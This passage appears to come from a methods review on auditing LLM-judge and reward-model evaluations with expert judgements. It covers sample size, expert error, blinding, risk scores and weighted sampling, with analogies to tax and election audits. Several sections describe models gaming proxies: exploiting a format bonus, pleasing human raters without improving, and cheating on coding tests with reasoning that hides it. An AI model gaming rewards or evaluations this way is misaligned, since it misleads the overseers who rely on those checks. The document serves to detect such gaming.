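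Whether two models count as equivalent can depend heavily on the threshold. *Humains-Junior* (2025) compared a small language model with GPT-4o on 500 factual questions. GPT-4o scored 0.8 points higher, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.5 to +4.1, so the two models are equivalent at a threshold of 5 points but not at 3. With large samples, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the threshold. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but all four differences were under 5 points and the researchers' limit was 10.

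A threshold chosen after the results are known supports only a tentative claim. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, applied a 7-point limit that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper called the analysis exploratory because it had neither set the limit in advance nor shown that 7 points was negligible.

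### How small the margins are in practice

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts and compare the answers of two anonymous models. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median margin was 0.32, which takes 26 judgements to detect. Six pairs (17.6 per cent) had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which requires 506 judgements. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts, 3 of 15 pairs had margins that small. Their median margin was 0.037, which requires 1,878 judgements.

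Fewer than a fifth of these pairs had small margins, although Lee presents them in the abstract as the usual case. The share was 41 per cent for pairs of models on BigCodeArena, where people judge programs after running them. That figure is rough because Lee included pairs with as few as ten decisive votes, and ten votes give a standard error of 16 points. Arena pairs are probably easier to separate than the cells in an audit, because they match models from different developers, whereas an audit compares variants of one model with their common starting point.

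A team can't easily estimate its own margin from a small pilot. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements and gives the example of a 56 per cent win rate in 50 judgements, which implies a full study of 731 judgements. But the 95 per cent interval for that win rate runs from about 42 to 70 per cent. If the true rate were 70 per cent, 66 judgements would be enough. If it were 50 per cent, there would be no difference for a study of any size to detect. It is safer to plan the full study around the smallest gain that would matter and use the pilot mainly to find faults in the instructions.

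### Spreading judgements over prompts

The prompts within a cell often fall into types. The Swahili leaflets, for instance, might cover vaccination, diet and medicine doses. Lee proves that sampling some types more heavily than their share of the cell often cannot help a team detect a gain sooner.

The proof adds up the information from each judgement, which is about 2δ² units of Kullback–Leibler divergence for a prompt with margin δ. If the total is K, any test's false alarm rate and miss rate must sum to at least ½e^(−K). At a margin of 0.10, a test therefore needs at least about 60 judgements to achieve a 5 per cent false alarm rate with 90 per cent power. The usual test needs 263, so the bound is loose. Lee notes that the theory supports the dependence on 1/δ² but not the exact constant.

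Lee then asks which allocation has the best worst case. In the worst case, the whole effect sits in the type with the fewest judgements relative to its share of the prompts. Proportional allocation gives each type judgements in line with its share, so no type has relatively few. Up to a constant factor, no other allocation does better in the worst case, which makes proportional allocation *minimax-optimal*. Lee applies this result to diffuse signal, meaning that all types have similar margins. Intuitively, a judgement is then equally useful for any type.

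Two-stage screening can help when the signal is concentrated in a few types. With m types, the first stage collects at least 10 × log m judgements on each, and the second uses the rest of the budget on the 10 to 30 per cent of types with the largest squared margins. By Lee's rule of thumb, the signal is concentrated enough if the top fraction q of types holds more than 1.5q of the total squared margin, so the top 20 per cent should hold more than 30 per cent. Even then, screening takes many judgements. With 20 types, the first stage alone needs about 600.

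Lee tested the method by resampling existing votes. On Arena, with prompts grouped into coarse types such as language, screening did not improve power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power across 15 pairs from 0.067 to 0.081, and the largest gain was 0.175. Both averages are barely above the 0.05 that false alarms alone would produce, so the practical benefit was slight.

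The theorem is about detecting one overall preference between two models. It does not imply that a team should spread its experts evenly over cells, because each cell needs its own verdict and the team may have good reasons to suspect some cells more than others. Squared margins also ignore direction, so a model that wins on diet leaflets and loses by the same margin on dosage leaflets has a strong signal by this measure even though its average gain is zero.

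### Experts make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that an expert picks the worse answer with probability e, whichever model wrote it. If the new answer is truly better on a share p of prompts, the expert prefers it on a share

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

An expert error rate of e multiplies the margin by (1 − 2e) and the required sample by 1/(1 − 2e)². Two experts who make independent errors agree with probability A = (1 − e)² + e². Because (1 − 2e)² equals 2A − 1, a team can estimate the increase in sample size from the rate at which experts agree.

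| Error rate | Two experts agree | A true 60% appears as | Sample grows by a factor of | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 1.0 | 263 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 58% | 1.6 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 56% | 2.8 | 730 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 54% | 6.3 | 1,640 |

The third column can mislead because experts make errors. If the new answer is better on 60 per cent of prompts and the proxy measures this correctly, experts with a 20 per cent error rate will still prefer the new answer on only 56 per cent. An auditor who subtracts one figure from the other will find a 4-point gap that comes entirely from expert error.

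Recent agreement figures suggest that such error rates are realistic for open-ended work. The 71 per cent agreement in Patwardhan and colleagues' study of professional tasks implies an error rate of about 18 per cent and a sample 2.4 times as large. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found 71.4 per cent agreement when three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, estimated 77 per cent agreement among researchers judging AI safety proposals, but they let the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only labels given with strong confidence. Experts working alone would probably agree less often.

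Agreement between experts gives only a rough estimate of their error, because experts can differ in taste without either being wrong, and can also share a mistake. Agreement also varies between cells. For the research reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. In *TextSeal* (2026), which tested whether people notice a watermark in generated text, annotators agreed most in English and Chinese and less in Arabic and Japanese. Using one sample size for all cells would therefore give some of them less statistical power than the team intended.

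Experts agree more when the questions are narrower. In *MKA* (2026), experts marked professional work against objective pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a computed value was within tolerance, and agreed 99.8 per cent of the time. However, experts can agree on every item of a checklist that omits an answer's main fault. People also tend to agree more when they compare two outputs than when they score each alone. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five annotators judged the aesthetic quality of images in both ways. At least four of the five agreed on 66 per cent of pairs when they compared the images directly, but on 53 per cent when the researchers derived the winner from separate scores.

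### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

A team could reduce expert error by asking several experts about each prompt. With a fixed budget, this means fewer prompts. If N judgements cover N/k prompts with k ratings each, the variance of the average is:

(k × variance between prompts + variance between ratings of one prompt) / N

The first term grows with k and the second does not change, so one rating per prompt gives the most precise average.

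Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, confirmed this for translation. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators. They then resampled these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, and checked how often a repeat study preserved all the significant differences found by the first. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document also helped. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning items at random, because a strict translator was then equally strict with all the systems.

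Other research favours more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons of two models using human ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness. On a set of conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, a comparison based on majority verdicts needed 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation. But on toxic comments, the same measure worked best with one rating per comment.

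The two groups of studies measure different things. Pandita and colleagues test how closely a model reproduces human opinion on each item, so they need to measure that opinion well, especially where people disagree. An audit that estimates an average win rate does not need a reliable verdict on any single prompt, so one rating per prompt is a sensible default, with more for tasks such as safety where the spread of opinion is part of the result.

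The number of experts matters in either case. If one person judges every Swahili leaflet, that person's tastes affect every verdict, and adding leaflets will not average them out. Pandita and colleagues found that analyses that ignore such links between ratings produce p-values that are too low. On the safety data, one comparison had a p-value of 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. On the toxicity data, where the same people rated whole batches of comments, accounting for the batches raised the budget needed for several measures from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

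A team should therefore divide each cell's prompts among several experts and record which expert judged each prompt. It also needs a second expert to rate a small random share of the prompts, because it cannot otherwise estimate how closely the experts agree.

### Ties

Experts often find no difference between two answers. Among the Lee pairs from Arena, the median tie rate was 11 per cent overall and 21 per cent where the margin was 0.10 or less. The formula excludes ties, so at a tie rate of 21 per cent, a team needs about 333 prompts to obtain 263 decisive verdicts.

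Counting a tie as half a win for each model makes the margin look smaller. With half of all verdicts tied, a 60 per cent win rate among the rest becomes 55 per cent overall. Ties also reduce the variance, so the halved margin doesn't mean the team needs four times as many prompts. A test that allows for the lower variance has about the same power as one that drops ties. It matters more to treat ties the same way for the experts and the proxy. If the team drops the experts' ties but counts the proxy's as half wins, it will create or hide a gap between their win rates.

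Ties are also informative when the aim is to show that a gain is negligible. TextSeal found no significant preference for or against watermarked text in any of five languages, but those tests excluded ties. It therefore added an equivalence test that included them, with a margin of 5 percentage points.

### Blinding and persuasive answers

Experts should not know which answer came from the new model or which one the proxy preferred, and they should see the answers in random order. Blinding is rarely complete. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Training can also give a configuration a recognisable style, and an expert who has judged fifty pairs may guess which answer is new.

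Expert errors are a more serious problem if training has made answers more appealing to human evaluators without making them better, because the errors then favour the new model instead of just shrinking the margin. Suppose the two models are equally good, but experts wrongly choose the new answer on 30 per cent of the prompts where the baseline's is better and make the opposite mistake on only 10 per cent. The average error rate is 20 per cent, as in the earlier table, but the new model now wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 per cent of comparisons. The team cannot distinguish this result from a real gain, and collecting more judgements would only make it more confident that the new model is better.

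Liu and colleagues found signs of this in summarisation. When people rated summaries without a reference summary, their ratings correlated strongly with general tastes unrelated to the article, which favoured longer summaries, and hardly at all with ratings made against a reference. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may learn to satisfy such tastes. An LLM judge often has the same preference for length, in which case the experts would confirm its mistake.

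As an alternative, they broke each reference summary into single facts and asked whether the new summary contained each one. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect), was about 0.75, compared with 0.49 and 0.66 in two earlier collections. In an audit, experts could check the claims in each answer against the source, then give an overall preference. If the new model wins on overall preference but not on the factual checks, the team has reason to suspect that style is driving the preferences.

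### When a biased metric beats the experts

Wei and Jia (2021) argue in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that small expert studies can be worse than an automatic metric at identifying the better of two systems. Human verdicts may be right on average, but a small sample of them is noisy. An automatic metric is biased but has almost no noise, because it can score every output, so it will be right more often if its bias is small.

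One study used resampling on 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2019 to separate errors due to a metric's bias from those due to chance in the human scores. BERTScore, a metric that compares a translation with a reference using a language model, ordered about 9 per cent of pairs wrongly because of bias. Human evaluation needed about 600 judgements per system to match that accuracy. Even annotators who always gave each sentence its correct score would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a difference of one point on the 100-point scale.

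The same reasoning applies to win rates. At a margin of δ, the chance that n expert comparisons favour the wrong model is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2δ√n. A proxy that orders 90 per cent of similar pairs correctly is therefore more reliable than the expert comparisons when n is below about 0.41/δ². This threshold is 41 judgements at a margin of 0.10, 164 at 0.05 and about 1,030 at 0.02.

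The advantage disappears when the metric's bias is large. On a set of summarisation systems, the best metric Wei and Jia tested put 29 per cent of pairs in the wrong order because of bias, while the human scores were wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Their analysis also treats the average human judgement as correct, although many of the translation judgements came from crowdworkers, who can differ systematically from professional linguists.

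The objection is weakest when a model has been trained against its proxy, which is often true of audited models and is when audits matter most. The developers of the translation systems had probably not optimised them for BERTScore, because the systems dated from 2019 or earlier and the published version of BERTScore from 2020. The result also concerns only which system is better, not the size of the gain.

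Wei and Jia's argument does count against overruling a proxy on the basis of a few verdicts. Suppose the team in the invented example had experts make 17 comparisons for every cell, and flagged each cell where they preferred the baseline more often. By chance, about 20 per cent of the 216 real gains would look like losses, as would half of the 24 spurious ones. The team would flag about 55 cells, 43 of which would have real gains.

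## Choosing which configurations to audit

The invented team can test 15 of its 240 cells thoroughly, at 263 comparisons per cell, or test more cells less thoroughly. Its chance of catching a particular spurious gain is the chance of selecting the cell where it occurs multiplied by the power of the test there. With a fixed budget, the team can raise one only by lowering the other.

### Breadth against depth

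Suppose the team selects cells at random and flags a cell when the experts' win rate is significantly below the proxy's 60 per cent. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, it will wrongly flag 2.5 per cent of the real gains it tests. On average, 4,000 comparisons then give these results:

| Cells audited | Comparisons per cell | Power | Spurious gains in the sample | Spurious gains caught | Real gains wrongly flagged |
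|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 267 | 90% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 133 | 64% | 3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 67 | 37% | 6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 120 | 33 | 21% | 12 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 240 | 17 | 13% | 24 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

A random sample of 15 of the 240 cells has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of the 24 spurious gains. That may be enough to show that the proxy sometimes fails, but the sample contains only 1.5 spurious gains on average. Spreading the same number of audits across all 240 cells catches about twice as many spurious gains as auditing 15, but it produces 16 times as many false alarms, so the share of flags that are correct falls from about 80 per cent to 36 per cent.

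If a flag blocks a release, the team should audit fewer cells and get a reliable verdict on each. If a flag only triggers more comparisons in a later round, a shallow first pass over more cells makes more sense. Random selection on this budget catches about an eighth of the spurious gains at best. To catch more, the team has to pick cells that are more likely than average to have spurious gains.

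### What a clean sample rules out

Sometimes an audit finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all cells is bad, then n randomly chosen cells are all good with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. A team whose sample is clean can reject any p that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. The largest share it cannot reject is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 15 clean cells, p is about 18 per cent, so as many as 42 of the 240 cells could still be bad. Bringing p below 5 per cent would require 59 clean cells. At 263 comparisons each, that is about 15,500 comparisons, nearly four times the budget.

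These figures need two small corrections. Because the number of cells is finite, a sample of 52 from 240 is enough for the 5 per cent bound. But a test with 90 per cent power misses one bad cell in ten. Allowing for those misses alone, up to 20 per cent of cells could still be bad after 15 test clean, and the 5 per cent bound takes 66 cells instead of 59.

The bound holds only for a random sample. If a developer picks 15 cells because experts in those languages were available, a clean result does not establish the bound for the other 225.

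Auditing a fixed percentage of cells protects small projects less than large ones. Suppose one cell in ten is bad and the rule is to audit 5 per cent. In a project with 240 cells, the rule selects 12, which have a 73 per cent chance of including a bad cell. In a project with 40 cells, it selects 2, and the chance falls to 19 per cent. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) describe this weakness in US election law in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*. California, for instance, required officials to recount 1 per cent of precincts by hand and then stop. Such audits generally do not control the risk of certifying the wrong winner. The researchers piloted *risk-limiting* audits, which guarantee a large minimum chance of a full hand count whenever the reported outcome is wrong.

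Hall and colleagues also point out that, for the same average error, a random sample is less likely to reveal the problem when the error is concentrated in a few cells. Suppose the proxy overstates the average gain across the 240 cells by one point. This could come from 24 cells overstated by 10 points each or from 6 cells overstated by 40. A random sample of 15 cells would include at least one bad cell 80 per cent of the time in the first case but only 32 per cent in the second.

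### Covering every model, task and language

A simple random sample can leave out a whole language. Each of the eight languages accounts for 30 cells, and a random sample of 15 cells has about a 13 per cent chance of including none from a given language, so on average about one of the eight gets no audit.

Stratified sampling prevents this. The team divides the cells into strata, here by language, and draws a fixed number at random from each, such as two cells from each of seven languages and one from the eighth. The team still knows every cell's selection probability. If cells in the same language tend to succeed or fail together, stratifying also makes the estimate of the overall failure rate more precise.

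Allocating audits in proportion to the number of users would give most of them to widely spoken languages. A team should therefore set a minimum for each rare language, because the proxy is often least reliable there and its failures would otherwise probably go unnoticed. But auditing a few cells in a language isn't enough to judge it, because even if both audited cells are clean, as many as 22 of the language's 30 cells could still be bad.

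A team may also want to cover tasks and configurations evenly. It can't afford every combination, but a *Latin square* balances all three factors at once. With three configurations (A, B and C), three tasks and three languages, there are 27 cells, of which the team audits nine:

| | Swahili | Telugu | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A | B | C |
| Dialogue | B | C | A |
| Maths | C | A | B |

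Each configuration appears once with every task and once with every language, so no configuration gets an easier set. Shuffling the labels before the audit gives every cell the same one-in-three chance of selection. For the full example, the team could pair each of the 5 tasks with each of the 8 languages and assign one configuration to each pair, making 40 cells with 100 comparisons each. The tests would have about 50 per cent power.

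A balanced design is efficient if the proxy gap is roughly the sum of a configuration effect, a task effect and a language effect. It works less well when only one combination fails. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, for example, models exploited a flawed format bonus on instruction data but not on health data. A nine-cell design has a two-in-three chance of omitting any given combination, and if it includes the failing one, the analysis may attribute the failure to the whole configuration.

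### Building a risk score

A risk score ranks cells by how likely their gains are to be spurious. It must use only information that exists before the experts start. Some of this comes from the training records: how far the model has moved from the baseline, how much preference data the reward model learned from, how strong the judge is, and whether the language has much training data. The earlier evidence on where proxies fail supports including each of these. The team can also add warning signs computed from the outputs.

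The size of the proxy gain is the easiest sign to check, but it is ambiguous. An unusually large gain may mean that the model has found something the judge overrates, but a large gain can also be overstated by more and still be real. If the proxy overstates the gain by 8 points, a proxy gain of 20 is still a true gain of 12, while a proxy gain of 5 is a true loss of 3. Gains that are out of line are more informative, such as when a configuration improves by 4 points in seven languages and by 15 in the eighth. In the invented example, all the proxy gains are equal, so they don't help in choosing which configurations to audit.

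Disagreement between judges is another sign that a gain may be spurious. If one judge reports a large gain and another reports none, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that a gain is real, because judges can share errors. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or prompts may be near copies, so adding another to the panel may provide little new information.

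*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters. Five models looked for 24 known faults in a benchmark for AI agents. The best single model found 54 per cent of them, and all five together found 83 per cent. Requiring at least three to agree reduced the figure to 46 per cent. Only one of the five reported cases where the benchmark's LLM judge favoured a single way of solving the task. One judge's objection should therefore raise a configuration's risk score, even if the majority is satisfied.

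The third sign is sensitivity to edits that should not matter. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five variants of an answer that change only its format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five that change its content but keep the format. A judge scores them all. With Δ as the average drop in score, the test computes:

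G = format Δ / (format Δ + content Δ)

A value close to 1 means the score depends mostly on format. The researchers flag answers with G above 0.6. The method is somewhat rough because one way it changes the content is by paraphrasing, and a good paraphrase should not affect quality.

Akter and colleagues combined this test with two other detectors and compared the results with human verdicts on 1,200 pairs of answers. They report that 74.2 per cent of the flags were correct (*precision*) and that the method flagged 78.6 per cent of the gamed answers (*recall*). In reinforcement learning tasks such as video games and simulated robots, precision was 78.4 per cent and recall was 81.7 per cent.

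The language model figures are probably a little high. They match those for the best of eight combinations of task and judge, and another table in the paper gives 71.7 and 75.2 per cent for the full method. One of the other two detectors also tracks the judge's correlation with human preferences, which requires the labels that selective audits are meant to save. Without that detector, precision was 69.2 per cent and recall 72.1 per cent. An earlier study by the same group, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), has a similar limitation because several of its detectors compare the proxy with the true objective.

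Even so, a score this good would help a great deal. Suppose it worked as well on whole cells as it did on single answers without the correlation detector. It would flag about 32 of the 240 cells, including 17 of the 24 with spurious gains, and miss the other 7. Auditing 15 of the flagged cells would uncover about 8 spurious gains, compared with an average of 1.5 in a random sample of 15 cells.

To apply the idea to a cell, the team can convert both models' answers to the same plain format and rerun the proxy. If the win rate drops from 60 to 53 per cent, most of the proxy gain came from formatting.

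Judge disagreement did somewhat worse than the full method in the same experiment. Disagreement among reward models had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.687, compared with 0.734 for the full method. Answer length alone scored 0.534.

### Checking the score at the budget available

Researchers often evaluate a risk score by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one. AUROC averages performance over every possible audit budget. The hypothetical team can audit about 6 per cent of its cells, so a score helps only if it ranks bad cells near the top.

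In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) compared the judge's own confidence with a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations as ways of predicting which maths answers were wrong. When only 5 per cent of the answers could be reviewed, the classifier found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the judge's confidence did, depending on the model and dataset. They caution that the classifier is not a general measure of confidence across domains.

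Simpler signals, such as a model's stated confidence, can also be unreliable in new settings. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the relation between stated confidence and correctness varies across models and tasks. A signal that worked for English summaries may therefore give poor rankings for Telugu maths.

A team with results from earlier audits can fit a regression to them and check how many known failures it ranks in the top 6 per cent. Without such results, the team can give each cell one point per risk factor. In both cases, it should set the formula before the audit, because the selection probabilities are no longer valid if someone adjusts the score after seeing which cells look embarrassing.

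### Sampling in proportion to risk and consequence

A spurious gain does more damage in a medical assistant with a million users than in a rarely used poetry tool, so some configurations matter more than others. Financial auditors face a similar choice among transactions of different sizes, and they commonly select each one with probability proportional to its reported value.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the reasoning in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*. Let wᵢ be transaction i's share of all the money and fᵢ the fraction of it that is misstated. The auditor wants to estimate the total misstated share, the sum of wᵢfᵢ. If the auditor draws transaction i with probability qᵢ, then wᵢfᵢ/qᵢ is an unbiased estimate of that total. The ideal qᵢ is proportional to wᵢfᵢ, because every draw then gives the same estimate, with zero variance.

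The auditor doesn't know fᵢ in advance, but can sample transactions in proportion to their value alone, or to their value multiplied by a predicted error. In simulations, sampling by value needed far fewer audits than uniform sampling, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. Including error predictions that were within 10 per cent of the truth reduced the number of audits further.

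Inaccurate predictions can distort the estimate. If the score rates a bad transaction as almost safe, qᵢ is tiny, and in the rare case that the auditor draws it, wᵢfᵢ/qᵢ is enormous. For scores of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues therefore keep sampling by value and use the score only to adjust the estimate. Their method measures how well the score has predicted errors so far and gives it little weight if the correlation is poor.

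An audit of a cell usually ends in a yes-or-no finding, which changes the ideal selection probabilities qᵢ. If cell i has consequence wᵢ and a chance pᵢ of being bad, it adds about wᵢ²pᵢ/qᵢ to the variance of the estimate. The total variance is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to wᵢ√pᵢ, so if two cells have equal consequence and one has four times the risk, it should have only twice the chance of selection. A team that cares only about catching failures would instead audit the cells with the highest wᵢpᵢ. Selecting cells with probability proportional to wᵢpᵢ is a reasonable compromise between estimating precisely and catching failures.

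For a budget of 15 cells, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Multiply each cell's risk score by its consequence, and divide by the total over all cells.
2. Multiply the result by 12, to distribute 12 of the 15 places by risk.
3. Add 3/240 to every cell, to distribute the other 3 places at random. The sum is the cell's inclusion probability. If it exceeds 1, set it to 1 and share the excess among the other cells.
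4. Arrange the cells in a line, each with a length equal to its inclusion probability. The line has a total length of 15. Choose a random starting point between 0 and 1, and take the cell at that point and at every whole unit after it.

The last step selects each cell with exactly the intended probability. Sorting the line by language first also spreads the sample across languages.

### Estimating the overall failure rate

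To correct for the excess of risky cells in its sample, the team can weight each finding by the inverse of the cell's chance of selection, a method known as Horvitz–Thompson estimation. A bad cell that had a 20 per cent chance of selection counts as five bad cells. The random share in step 3 gives every cell at least a 1.25 per cent chance of selection, so no weight exceeds 80. Without that share, a cell's weight could be in the thousands.

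Suppose the risk score divides the 240 cells into 40 high-risk ones, 12 of which have spurious gains, and 200 low-risk ones, which contain the other 12. Assume also that the experts' verdicts are correct. The team can split its 15 audits between the groups in several ways:

| High-risk cells audited | Low-risk cells audited | Spurious gains in the sample | Standard error of the estimated total (true total: 24) |
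|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all 240 | | 1.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.9 | 17 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 22 |
| 14 | 1 | 4.3 | 48 |

Auditing 8 high-risk and 7 low-risk cells nearly doubles the number of spurious gains in the sample, with almost no loss of precision. The sample's raw failure rate would average 19 per cent, while the true rate is 10 per cent, so weights are essential to correct the estimate. Auditing 14 high-risk cells and 1 low-risk cell finds more failures, but the single low-risk cell then has to represent 200.

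All the standard errors are large compared with the true total of 24, so auditing fifteen cells cannot give a precise failure rate under any of these designs. A team that needs a precise rate should audit more cells with fewer comparisons in each.

### Tax audits

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also needs both to find people who underpay and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. It has traditionally audited a stratified random sample of returns for the estimate and, separately, suspicious returns to recover money.

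*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one sample could serve both purposes. It used tax returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had already audited at random, so the audit result for each was known. Each simulated policy could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year and received the results a year later. A model trained on past results predicted how much tax auditing each return would yield.

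Their own method sorts the returns into bins by predicted yield. It picks a bin at random, favoring bins with higher average predictions, then draws a return at random from that bin. Since every return has a known chance of selection, weighting each sampled return by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate.

| Selection method | Tax recovered | Average bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found nothing |
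|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Risk bins with inverse weighting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money but gave the most biased estimate of the total. The researchers had to base that estimate on the model's predictions, and the model had learned mostly from suspicious returns. Choosing about 10 per cent of the audits at random cut the bias by more than half. Sampling from the bins almost eliminated the bias and recovered 93 per cent as much money as auditing only the highest predictions, though the estimate varied more from sample to sample.

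The researchers also estimated the total from the random share alone. This estimate is unbiased in theory, but its standard deviation rose to 37.4 per cent because the share was so small. A team that has both random and risk-based audits should therefore use all of them, with weights.

Auditing the cells about which the risk model is least certain is not necessarily better than auditing those with the highest predicted risk. High uncertainty can mean that a cell is unexplored, but it can also mean that results of that type are noisy. Henderson and colleagues tested two tax audit policies that favored uncertain cases, and neither recovered more than choosing the highest predictions. The policies selected more people with high incomes, whose returns were harder to predict, but did not uncover more unpaid tax among them.

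The comparison with model evaluation is limited because the simulated tax agency had hundreds of audits a year and several years of results to learn from. A team with 15 audits and no history would probably get a worse risk model and a much less stable estimate.

The IRS has since moved towards a combined design. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, describes a sample of 4,000 returns a year. The IRS draws 1,500 at random from subgroups defined by how likely they are to reveal new or rarely seen kinds of error, and selects the other 2,500 for their predicted yield. The random share is 37.5 per cent, much larger than in the experiment.

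The smaller total leaves fewer returns from minority groups. The research sample used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed a tax credit for low earners, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. IRS officials expect this to make it harder to produce estimates for specific groups. A minimum quota for each rare language guards against the same problem.

GAO also reports that auditors detected $145 billion a year in underreported individual tax for 2014 to 2016, which the IRS raised to $278 billion to account for what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. Inverse weighting can't correct for what auditors miss, because it only extrapolates from their verdicts. If experts overlook half the spurious gains in the cells they examine, the weighted failure rate will be about half what it should be.

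The IRS adopted its new selection method before evaluating it or setting performance targets, which GAO criticised in a 2024 report. By December 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had carried out only 2 of the 16 recommendations in that report and two related ones. An evaluation team can avoid this problem by stating in advance how much higher it expects the failure rate to be in high-risk cells than in randomly chosen ones. If the rates are similar, the score isn't identifying the cells more likely to fail.

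### A test on AI agents

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used risk-based selection to look for failures in an airline booking agent. The data were 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios, such as changing a flight or cancelling a reservation. Each scenario had an impact score from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. The aim was to choose trials that maximized the total impact score of the observed failures.

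Their method estimates each scenario's failure rate from its features and the results so far. For each scenario, it draws a random value from the range of plausible rates and multiplies it by the impact score, then runs the scenario with the highest product. This technique, Thompson sampling, tries uncertain scenarios often at first and less often as evidence builds up. With only 50 trials, it recovered 86.1 per cent of the highest achievable total, compared with 24.9 per cent for uniform allocation. It used 2.8 per cent of its trials on scenarios that never failed, while uniform allocation used 34.2 per cent.

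A simple method was enough to gain most of this advantage. A rule that multiplied impact by the observed failure rate, and occasionally chose at random, recovered 82.1 per cent. Using the failure rate alone recovered 66.5 per cent. For a team with little time, a basic score that includes impact is probably enough.

The figures would not carry over directly to an audit of 240 cells, because the objective counts repeated failures of one scenario separately, whereas an auditor who confirms the same spurious gain several times has found only one. With 6 to 17 recorded trials per scenario, a policy could in principle reach the maximum at 50 trials from about five scenarios.

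Failures were also common. The paper's cost figures imply that about 42 per cent of uniformly chosen trials failed, so the method received useful feedback almost immediately. In the invented example, only 10 per cent of cells are bad, and it takes hundreds of comparisons to learn whether a given cell is bad.

The study used one agent, based on GPT-4o, in one domain, and replayed stored results instead of running new trials. The adaptive methods' advantage also shrank as the budget grew. At 700 trials, they recovered more than 99 per cent, while uniform allocation recovered 81.2 per cent. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury add that a scenario with few trials is unexamined and should not count as safe.

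### Failures that no score anticipates

Evidence supports the objection that a risk score finds only the kinds of failure its designers already know about. Akter and colleagues tried their stress test on three kinds of fault that do not depend on format: confident false statements, flattery of the user and invented citations. It caught only 12 to 18 per cent of cases. If the 24 spurious gains in the example were of this kind, the test would flag about 4 of them, along with some 14 real gains. Auditing a flagged cell would still be about twice as likely to find a spurious gain as auditing a random one, but the test would miss the other 20.

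Work by the research group EleutherAI shows how an impressive score can mislead. The group tried to predict early in training which ways of cheating on coding tests a model would learn. Its method separated all 16 cases correctly, but the task was mostly to tell a model trained on cheating from models that were not. The group warns that real training can produce exploits that nobody is monitoring. A search for suspicious language would also have missed most of the earliest successful exploits, because the model's reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass".

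An audit that excludes all low-risk cases can't measure failures among them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about Indian financial regulation. At first, an LLM judge reviewed only the answers that a strict automatic scorer had marked wrong. This could reveal correct answers that the scorer had rejected, but not wrong answers that it had accepted. The researchers could estimate the second error only after extending the review to every answer.

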